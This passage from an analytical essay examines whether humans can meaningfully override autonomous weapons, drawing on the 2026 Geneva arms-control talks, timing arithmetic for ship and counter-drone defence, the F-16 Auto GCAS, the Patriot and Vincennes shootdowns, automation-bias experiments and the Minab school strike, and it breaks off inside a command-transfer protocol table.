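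The report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with it. Support for a binding treaty had grown. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. By halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 18 November, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

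The talks continued through the final night and ended just before 5 am on 21 November, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, but majority support wasn't enough. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might create no legal obligations. The Guardian's account emphasises Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both Russia and the United States.

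States didn't agree to start negotiating a new protocol, which would bind those that joined it. The expert group will keep working on the text until 2028, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The group is also left to recommend whether the text should have legal force, so it may be up to two more years before states know whether it will be a treaty or voluntary guidelines.

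Governments can still apply a stricter standard to their own forces. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), a research paper for the German parliament, includes effective means of intervention among its criteria for meaningful human control and treats weapons that have lost their data link as a special case. At the UN, the consensus rule makes it difficult to turn such criteria into binding law. Türkiye said in September that the group's work should neither lead to nor form the basis for a binding instrument, and it could block a binding text by itself even if Russia and the United States changed their minds.

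## Is there time to override?

Much of the argument in Geneva was about whether a person could act in time. Singapore, for instance, doubted that anyone could intervene meaningfully against threats that arrive within seconds. We can check whether there is time for a particular weapon and threat with simple arithmetic.

An override takes five steps. The operator has to notice the warning, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and the command then has to take effect. Suppose these steps take *n*, *u*, *d*, *s* and *e* seconds, and the action becomes irreversible *T* seconds after the operator's first warning. The override works only if

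*n* + *u* + *d* + *s* + *e* < *T*

In these terms, the decision window is *T* − *s* − *e*. *T* starts when the warning reaches a person, which may be well after the radar first detects something.

In a hypothetical case, an operator might need two seconds to notice an alert, five to understand it and three to decide. If the command takes one second to send and one to take effect, the whole override takes 12 seconds.

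### A missile 25 kilometres away

A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying 3 metres above the water until it is about 25 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in about 83 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, it takes 25 seconds.

The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose the ship's interceptor flies at 1,000 metres per second and has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres out, and the system needs 10 seconds to build a reliable track before it alerts anyone. In consent mode, the operator then has this long to approve a launch:

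| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to impact on the ship | 83.3 s | 25 s |
| Less the missile's last 5 km | 16.7 s | 5 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Less the time to build a track | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for the human | 51.7 s | 5 s |

An operator who needs 12 seconds to approve the launch has about 40 seconds to spare against the slower missile but is seven seconds too late against the faster one.

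A captain may also want time to fire a second interceptor if the first misses. If the first interceptor has to meet the missile 10 kilometres out, the operator has 30 seconds to approve the launch against the slower missile. Against the faster one, the operator would have to approve it five seconds before the alert appeared.

A veto over the ship's close-in gun has a different deadline, because the operator only has to give it before the gun fires. If the gun opens fire at 1.5 kilometres and the same alert reaches the crew, they have about 68 seconds to veto firing at the slower object and 13.5 seconds to veto firing at the faster one. The 12-second operator has enough time in both cases, though only barely for the faster object. But if nobody knows about the object until the gun's own radar detects it at 5 kilometres, the crew has only 11.7 or 3.5 seconds, even with no delay for building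 a track, and the operator is too late in both cases. The length of the warning can therefore matter as much as the missile's speed.

### How fast people respond

The 12 seconds are invented because published response times for air-defence crews are hard to find. Pilots' response times are better documented. A report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), notes that the rules for airliners' collision-avoidance equipment assume a pilot needs five seconds to respond to an instruction to climb or descend.

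That is a planning assumption for a fairly easy task, since the pilot knows what the alert means and has practised the response. An air-defence operator may have to work out whether the object is a missile, so five seconds seems closer to a minimum than a typical time. Even an operator who responded in five seconds would miss the five-second deadline in the table once we add two seconds for the command.

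LeClair and colleagues also report that US Air Force test teams consider a dive towards the ground routine if it leaves more than eight seconds to recognise and correct an error. The risk becomes medium below four seconds and high below 2.5. Below 1.5 seconds, the teams require a well-tested, trusted automatic recovery system. These thresholds are for alert specialists who know exactly which danger to expect, and nobody has validated the risk levels statistically. Most crews on a long watch would presumably need more time.

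### Slow drones and loitering munitions

A loitering munition that flies at 50 metres per second takes 500 seconds, or more than eight minutes, to cover 25 kilometres. Suppose the defenders use an interceptor drone that flies at 100 metres per second and has to hit the munition at least a kilometre out. The munition reaches that distance after 480 seconds. Building a track takes 10 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes another 10, which leaves the operator 460 seconds. That is enough to study the video, call the neighbouring unit and ask whether the incoming drone is theirs.

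Small drones are hard to detect, though. If the radar first picks one up at 3 kilometres, the operator has 20 seconds. If each decision takes 12 seconds and the operator has to judge drones one at a time, there is time for one drone but not for two that arrive together. With the longer warning, the same operator could judge 38. A counter-drone crew may therefore have time to veto the response to a single drone but not to every drone in a raid, even though each drone is just as slow.

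For the side that launches the munition, the time to refuse a particular target starts only when the munition reports that target to its operator, even if it has been searching for an hour. If it then dives immediately from a kilometre away at 80 metres per second, it hits in 12.5 seconds. Our operator needs 13 seconds, including a one-second delay on the video, and so is too late to stop it.

If the designers add a hold like Oktenli's, making the munition circle for a minute before it dives, the operator has more than 70 seconds. The target may escape in that time, but the attacker can accept that risk. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile can't add such a delay. This seems to me the most useful distinction for the live-override view, because requiring armies to slow their weapons down makes sense for attacks they start and much less sense for attacks they receive.

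### Choosing the mode beforehand

When an engagement leaves no time to override, a crew can still decide beforehand how its weapons will behave. The US Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires them to describe what a system can and can't do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes, and how crews enter doctrine by hand to adjust and select the automatic reactions. On Aegis ships, this doctrine takes the form of statements that set the conditions for automatic action.

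Phalanx offers a simpler choice between manual mode, in which an operator has to fire the gun, and automatic mode. According to a manufacturer's brochure, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, the gun can do everything by itself, from searching for targets to assessing whether it has destroyed them. The operator can still use a manual override to break off from a target.

That override cannot recall rounds already fired. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* reports that Phalanx fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, which is 50 to 75 a second. If the rounds take two seconds to reach the target, 100 to 150 are still in the air when the gun stops.

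| System and mode | What people settle beforehand | What they can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, with an operator approving launches | Which weapons need approval | Any launch, by withholding approval |
| Aegis, acting on a doctrine statement | The conditions that trigger a response | Later launches, if they change the settings in time |
| Phalanx, manual | That an operator must fire | Any burst, by not firing |
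| Phalanx, automatic | When and where to leave the gun in this mode | The rest of a burst, but not rounds in the air |
| Counter-drone gun | Whether each engagement needs approval | Later shots, but not rounds in the air |
| Counter-drone jammer | Which signals to jam, and where | The jamming, at any moment |

The jammer leaves more room for error because its effect may be reversible. If an operator jams a friendly drone and notices the mistake five seconds later, the drone may recover its link, whereas a drone hit by gunfire is lost. A crew with little time might therefore let the jammer act automatically and keep the gun in consent mode. This arrangement works less well against drones that navigate without a radio link.

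### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Engineers working on the F-16 fighter had a similar timing problem, but the threat was hitting the ground rather than a missile. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control shortly before impact, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back.

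The Air Force first tried to prevent ground collisions with warnings. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) explain in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* why these didn't work well enough. A warning must come early enough for the pilot to react, but early warnings are often unnecessary, so pilots learn to ignore them. An unconscious pilot can't respond at all. Extra training didn't solve the problem either. An automatic system doesn't need to allow for human reaction time, so it can act later and interrupt less often.

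Its designers gave it three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not prevent pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

If two rules conflict, the higher-priority one applies. When a recovery might damage the aircraft or obstruct the mission, the system becomes inactive, even though its purpose is to prevent collisions. The FAA's *GCAS Introduction* defends this order by arguing that pilots would turn off a system that kept interrupting them, leaving them unprotected, and that unnecessary pull-ups could distract or disorient them.

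### When the system takes over

Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and then pulled up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It also scans the map ahead, usually in a fan shape, divides that area into strips and takes the highest point in each to build a simple profile of the ground. If the predicted recovery path touches this profile, the system starts the recovery.

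The system tests whether a recovery started now would still clear the ground, so a pilot can dive steeply at a hillside without triggering it as long as there is still room to pull up.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes test flights used to find out how late the system should act. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their comfort limit, and then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Researchers used the results to define a "nuisance budget", the time between when an automatic recovery would stop seeming premature and when it would only just clear the ground. In interviews with 15 test pilots, the main reason they gave for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms.

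### How the pilot can stop it

The developers first let pilots override the recovery completely. Test flights in 1998 changed their minds, according to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account by a journalist who flew in the test aircraft. The test director, Mark Skoog, said that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude if the pilot pushed the wrong way.

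In one demonstration, the aircraft was descending at about 900 feet per second when the system took over, and its lowest point during the recovery was 280 feet above the safety floor set for the test. At that speed, a delay of 0.3 seconds would have used up 270 of those feet.

The team therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder, and could cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch on the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. The display usually gave a five-second warning, in which two arrowheads moved toward each other and met at the moment of takeover.

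Those details describe the test version. In the version in service, pilots can end a recovery at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, and can switch the system off, according to Lyons and colleagues. But the 1998 tests suggest that a brief, partial correction can be worse than either leaving the system alone or taking over properly. The same might be true when an operator nudges a weapon's aim in its last second.

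### The record so far

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pages are undated, so the lower count may be older. Air Combat Command describes one case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn and was less than four seconds from death. The instructor knew the student couldn't wake up in time, but the aircraft rolled upright and climbed.

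Counting saves involves some judgement. The EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center attributes three F-22 recoveries to the software, while Lockheed Martin attributes one. Auto GCAS also needs power and working sensors. It was among the systems that failed when an F-16 in South Korea had a partial electrical failure soon after take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Even so, the record is good enough to attract new customers. On 2 December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit a system of this kind to its F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) identifies the system as Auto GCAS.

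### Why a weapon is a harder case

Auto GCAS shows that people will accept a machine that takes over in the last seconds if its designers choose the moment carefully. It is much weaker evidence that a weapon should do the same. Auto GCAS avoids terrain that is fixed and already mapped, while a weapon has to identify moving objects, and an enemy may be trying to fool it.

An unnecessary pull-up is also usually less serious than an unnecessary shot, because it interrupts the pilot for a few seconds and causes some discomfort, while the shot may kill someone. Auto GCAS normally puts at risk the same person it is designed to save, whereas a ship that fires on an airliner misidentified as a missile endangers passengers it was not protecting.

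LeClair and colleagues argue that a ground-avoidance system needn't be perfect. Because it takes over when a crash is already likely, it only has to fail less often than an average pilot would with the same time left. But they limit this argument to systems that can turn an already catastrophic situation back into a normal one, and warn that it doesn't generally apply to autonomous systems. A gun that stops a real missile arguably meets that condition, but the same gun creates a catastrophe if it fires at an airliner, and its software may not be able to distinguish the two targets.

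The order of the rules doesn't transfer easily either, because a gun that became inactive in uncertain cases might let a missile through. But designers can use the same method of measuring how long people can still act usefully and setting the handover after that point.

### Which engagements leave room

A live override is most realistic when a slow weapon is attacking a stationary target, the link works, and the attack can be delayed until an operator responds. It is also realistic in defence against a single slow drone or a subsonic missile that the crew detects early. It is not realistic against a very fast missile that appears at short range, or against a raid in which each object needs its own decision. In those cases, people can set modes and limits beforehand and perhaps stop the next shot.

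A decision to override has no effect if it comes too late, however good it is. Even with enough time, people can decide badly, as the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* did when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Many cases lie in between, such as a munition with a 15-second dive or a counter-drone gun with 20 seconds' warning. The average response time isn't enough to determine whether a crew can override in time in these cases. If a crew averages 12 seconds but takes longer than 15 seconds in a quarter of its responses, a quarter of its overrides will miss a 15-second limit.

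A navy could measure whether crews have time to override by adding friendly aircraft to exercises without telling the crew. It would record when each alert reached a person, when that person pressed "hold" and when the weapon stopped. The trials would have to include tired crews, several objects at once and, for remote weapons, jammed or delayed links. They should also include real threats, or crews could score well by pressing "hold" every time. The navy should report the share of necessary overrides that took effect in time, separately for each type of threat and detection distance.

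## Do people override when they should?

Even with plenty of time, a supervisor may let a bad shot go ahead or stop a good one. A live override protects people only if supervisors notice the system's mistakes and don't add too many of their own.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, such as firing at an aircraft because the software wrongly labels it a missile, and errors of omission, such as failing to act because the software gave no alert. Both become more likely when people stop paying attention to a machine that rarely requires their intervention, which is known as loss of vigilance. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when it is more reliable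 than their own judgement.

People may supervise software less well as it becomes more accurate. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more of these errors with automation that was consistently highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade cuts a system's mistakes from 10 to 1 in every 100 recommendations, but the share that the supervisor catches falls from 80% to 30%. Uncaught mistakes still fall from 2 to 0.7 per 100, so the upgrade is worth having, but the supervisor now misses most of the remaining mistakes.

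### Two Patriot shootdowns

Some of the best-documented failures come from US Patriot air-defence units in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Hawley (2007) examined them for the Army Research Laboratory in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The US units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

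On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at almost 18,000 feet. The British inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), says the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Tornado didn't answer the electronic challenge that identifies friendly aircraft. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew fired.

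Several things had gone wrong before then. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for an unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. And because the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, they were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land.

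According to the British summary, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley and Americans for Responsible Innovation both give less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes between the misclassification and the aircraft's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals. But if the inquiry is right about the minute, the crew had more time than the popular story of a helpless operator suggests. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

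Accounts also conflict on which mode the system was in. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) distinguish a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew responds to the system's query, from an automatic mode that fires without crew input. The slides say the shootdowns were "believed" to have happened in automatic mode. The British summary says the crew launched the missile, which sounds more like semi-automatic mode. (It also calls the battery "autonomous", but only because it was working without its usual links to headquarters.) If the British account is right, requiring approval didn't save the Tornado, because the crew agreed with the system.

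SpaceNews reports that a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 two days later. The following week, the Patriot system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names him as Lieutenant Nathan White. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the case as a death "upon approval to fire". This matches Americans for Responsible Innovation's account of the mistaken "ready" order only if "approval" refers to that order. Public accounts are much less clear about what this crew saw and how long they had.

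*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted those rules among the causes, along with training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

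Hawley traces that trust to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training didn't cover this. Crews practised routines more than judgement, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

Two of the 11 engagements (18%) were mistaken. That isn't the rate at which crews failed to override, because the total leaves out any cases where a crew recognised a false alarm and held fire.

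### When the crew got it wrong

In July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. That may give the software too much credit, since people had to interpret the data it displayed, but the data were largely right. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's recordings showed an airliner climbing normally, while members of the crew reported an aircraft descending towards them. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

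The Patriot crew trusted a system that was wrong, so teaching crews to doubt their screens might have saved the Tornado. That training wouldn't have helped the airliner, because the *Vincennes* crew misread a system that was mostly right.

A supervisor reduces the number of errors only by catching more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose software classifies 1,000 tracks and gets 20 wrong. If a supervisor catches 16 of those mistakes but wrongly reverses 3% of the 980 correct classifications, they add about 29 errors, and the total rises from 20 to about 33. The more accurate the software, the easier it is for a supervisor to add more errors than they remove. The supervisor might still be worth having if each of the 16 mistakes would have destroyed an airliner and the 29 new ones only caused short delays.

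The *Vincennes* case counts against assuming that a human check always makes a weapon safer. It doesn't show that the ship would have done better in automatic mode, because that would have depended on the conditions people had set for firing. If those conditions had been badly written, the system could still have killed the same passengers.

### Aircraft silhouettes and wrong advice

Researchers have used simpler tasks to measure how often people follow bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) drew on an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian participants all lived in cities. The experiment took place in 2022, before AI chatbots became common, so its findings about public attitudes are partly out of date.

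Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

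Across the full sample, people changed their answers more often when they thought the adviser was well tested. Those with the least AI background were slightly averse to AI advice, and those with a little more relied on it too much, but this overreliance levelled off among those with the most. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the survey provides little evidence about experts.

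In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to the AI's answer about 8% of the time when it was wrong (95% confidence interval 4–12%), and civilians about 18% (15–21%). These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI.

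The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice, even if it is sometimes wrong. The statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of this difference in accuracy, and the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. This figure looks doubtful because it is a share of all the rounds analysed, including those in which the AI was wrong. It may also count people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The 702 civilians each did five easy rounds, or 3,510 in total, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 1,580 easy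 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 1,592, so it doesn't seem to have excluded rounds in which the person and the AI agreed.

If so, the 8% and 18% may also be too low, because a person who had already made the AI's mistake couldn't switch to it. The experiment still shows that people can follow wrong advice when the correct answer is in front of them. It doesn't test errors of omission, and its "AI" recommendations were scripted, not produced by a current model. Few published experiments study serving officers using their current targeting tools.

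### Consent and veto with a distracted supervisor

The aircraft experiment required an active answer, as consent mode does, so it couldn't measure how well people supervise in veto mode. The MIT slides suggest that a semi-automatic Patriot makes its crew think more but takes longer to respond, which is plausible but isn't a measurement.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) directly compared manual control, consent and veto by having people supervise one, two or four simulated remotely operated vehicles. Consent had some clear performance advantages over the other two. The study is old and used simulated vehicles, so it is only modest evidence about a crew with a modern weapon.

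The advantage of consent depends on how supervisors fail. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations to fire, of which 100 are wrong. The supervisor is distracted 10% of the time and doesn't respond. When paying attention, the supervisor accepts one in five of the wrong recommendations. For simplicity, assume they never reject a correct one.

| | Veto mode | Consent mode |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shots while the supervisor is distracted | 10 | 0 |
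| Wrong shots that the supervisor accepts | 18 | 18 |
| Correct shots that don't happen because nobody responds | 0 | 90 |

Consent mode prevents 10 wrong shots but also blocks 90 correct ones. That may be a good choice near a town but a terrible one on a ship under attack. Consent mode also doesn't prevent the 18 wrong shots that the supervisor reviewed and approved, which are the most similar to the Tornado case.

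### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN reporting carried by the American television station KEYT.

The United States was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing targets, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Many people therefore suspected that AI had chosen the school.

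The main reported facts come from unnamed officials and others who described a preliminary military investigation. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. The school building had once been part of an adjacent Iranian base, and officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed the findings to The Washington Post (2026). Israel said it had no role in the strike.

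The deeper cause is less certain. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings came from the Pentagon's software for developing targets. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says that an unreleased review cited old intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and reliance on Palantir's system. Despite the headline, the Pentagon hasn't publicly blamed the AI.

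Other unnamed sources reject that explanation. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed humans. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, 2026).

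No official findings are public. Lawmakers told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that the general who led the independent review submitted an initial version in April. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the release of the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to a Bloomberg story cited in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). It was still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

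If the warnings existed and people ignored them, the failure was partly the opposite of automation bias, because people dismissed software that was right. They may also have trusted Maven's target list too much. Both errors could have occurred, since one program can present a convincing target while another warns that the data behind it are old. A general instruction to trust AI less, or more, wouldn't address both problems.

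A school building can't move, so nobody needed to identify it within seconds. At half an hour each, checking 1,000 targets would still take 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock for a day, but planners could do much of that before a war starts. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The Carnegie Endowment's Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review intelligence on AI-generated targets. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses gave Congress a similar warning in September. However, Kahn and colleagues think initial reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected fighters, were probably wrong that operators had only seconds to judge each target.

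On the available evidence, people created the coordinates for the Minab strike and presumably approved it, so it isn't a case of a weapon acting by itself. It is a warning about relying on human approval as the main safeguard when nobody has checked the information that approval is based on.

### Training and better screens

Training is the most popular remedy, and the cadets' results are encouraging. But Kahn and colleagues didn't test the same people before and after training, so they can't show how much it helped.

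The Army later revised Patriot's software and tested it in 2006 with a new coordination centre that gave commanders a wider view of the airspace. Hawley's team found that the test crews completed their training events without meeting the performance goals. Mistaken engagements of friendly forces, and the conditions that lead to them, were still much too frequent in the test. This evidence is old and covers only one version of Patriot, but it suggests that training hours should not be counted as proof of competence.

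The Defense Science Board, an independent panel that advises the US defense secretary, recommended training crews on confusing scenarios that include surprises. That should prepare them better than repeating familiar drills. Hawley reports changes to Patriot training along these lines but gives no figures for their effect on mistaken shots.

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the screen described the adviser as extensively tested. The same information made almost no difference to the matched civilians. This suggests that interface labels about testing can influence trained users. But these labels don't show whether a particular recommendation is right, since a well-tested system can still make errors such as mistaking a Tornado jet for a missile.

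More explanation isn't always better. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or take too much mental effort can increase misplaced trust. A screen that made the officer look at a recent satellite image before approving a target would probably help more than one that displayed "87% confidence".

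### Fewer targets and second opinions

Giving each operator fewer systems or targets should leave more time to think, but militaries are giving each operator more. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an American unit of 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. The smaller unit may still be worse at noticing mistakes. To set a sensible limit, a commander would need to know how many targets a modern officer can review before accuracy falls, but none of the experiments described here measures this.

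A required second check, like Oktenli's gate, helps most if it uses different information from the first. If two officers each approve 20% of wrong targets and make their mistakes independently, only 4% of wrong targets get past both. In Minab, another signature from someone looking at the same old data might not have changed the outcome.

The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services like Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This could catch a school that a military database lists as part of a base. The check would need protection against the "expediency" that CNN's sources describe, perhaps by blocking the strike until someone resolves the warning. No published results yet seem to show how many mistakes such a check would catch or how many false alarms it would create.

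Santoro's proposal in the Modern War Institute, that operators watch for system-wide failure, has a different weakness, which is that people lose vigilance when they watch a usually reliable system. Santoro would give operators technology to help detect problems, which may reduce the difficulty without removing it.

A check after a strike can reveal mistakes that everyone missed beforehand, although it can't save the victims. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries can't know whether AI tools make things better or worse unless they assess the results. He also said that militaries don't get AI tools with features that address civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

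## Can a transfer of command be made exact?

A supervisor who notices a mistake in time can correct it only if the weapon still accepts that supervisor's orders. Suppose a ground commander has just transferred command of an uncrewed aircraft to a pilot flying nearby. The pilot sees a bus beside the target and orders an abort, but the ground commander thinks the transfer failed and orders the aircraft to continue. The aircraft needs a rule for which order to follow, and both people need to know who is in command.

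Engineers write rules like this as a protocol, which lists the messages each party can send and what the others must do when they receive them. Even a small protocol shows which parts of a command transfer can be exact.

### A protocol for three parties

In this example, the uncrewed aircraft keeps the official record of who is in command. That person's console sends it a short "still here" signal, called a heartbeat, every second. A transfer from the ground commander to the pilot can be in one of five states:

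| State | Who has command | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The ground commander | The commander offers the aircraft to the pilot |
| Offered | Still the ground commander | The pilot accepts, refuses, or lets the offer lapse after 20 seconds |
| Accepted | Still the ground commander | The commander releases the aircraft or withdraws the offer |
| Released | Nobody | The aircraft records the pilot as the new holder |
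| Lost link | The recorded holder, who can't reach the aircraft | The aircraft follows stored instructions until contact returns or someone else takes command |

In a normal transfer, the ground commander sends an offer. The pilot confirms the aircraft's identity, checks its fuel and current activity, and sends an acceptance. The commander then sends a release, and the aircraft records the pilot as the new holder and sends both people a confirmation. The "released" state normally lasts a fraction of a second. The holder can send an abort at any time, and the aircraft enters the "lost link" state after three seconds without a heartbeat.

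The offer should mention any attack under way. A pilot who accepts an aircraft ten seconds before it strikes also accepts the strike and has very little time to judge it.

Each offer also needs a number. Suppose the pilot accepts offer 1, but the acceptance is delayed, and the commander withdraws the offer and makes offer 2, which the pilot intends to refuse. If the old acceptance arrives now, the commander may take it as the answer to offer 2 and release the aircraft to a pilot who doesn't want it. A number on each message prevents this. It also lets the aircraft discard an order that the commander sent before the handover but arrived afterward.

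### Four requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a way of making exact statements about what happens over time. *Lecture 13* (Murray, 2009), a set of slides on controlling groups of vehicles, describes a system's state as a snapshot of all its variables and its behaviour as a sequence of these states. A requirement specifies which sequences are acceptable.

In temporal logic, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The usual logical symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", and → for "if … then". As Murray points out, basic temporal logic orders events but doesn't measure the time between them, so an abort that took effect a year later would still satisfy "eventually". Engineers can add time limits, and here ◇≤5 means "within five seconds".

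Let *G* mean that the ground commander holds command, *P* that the pilot does, *A* that the pilot has accepted the current offer, *V* that whoever holds command sends a valid abort, and *S* that the aircraft has stopped its attack. The time limits are invented.

| Requirement | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
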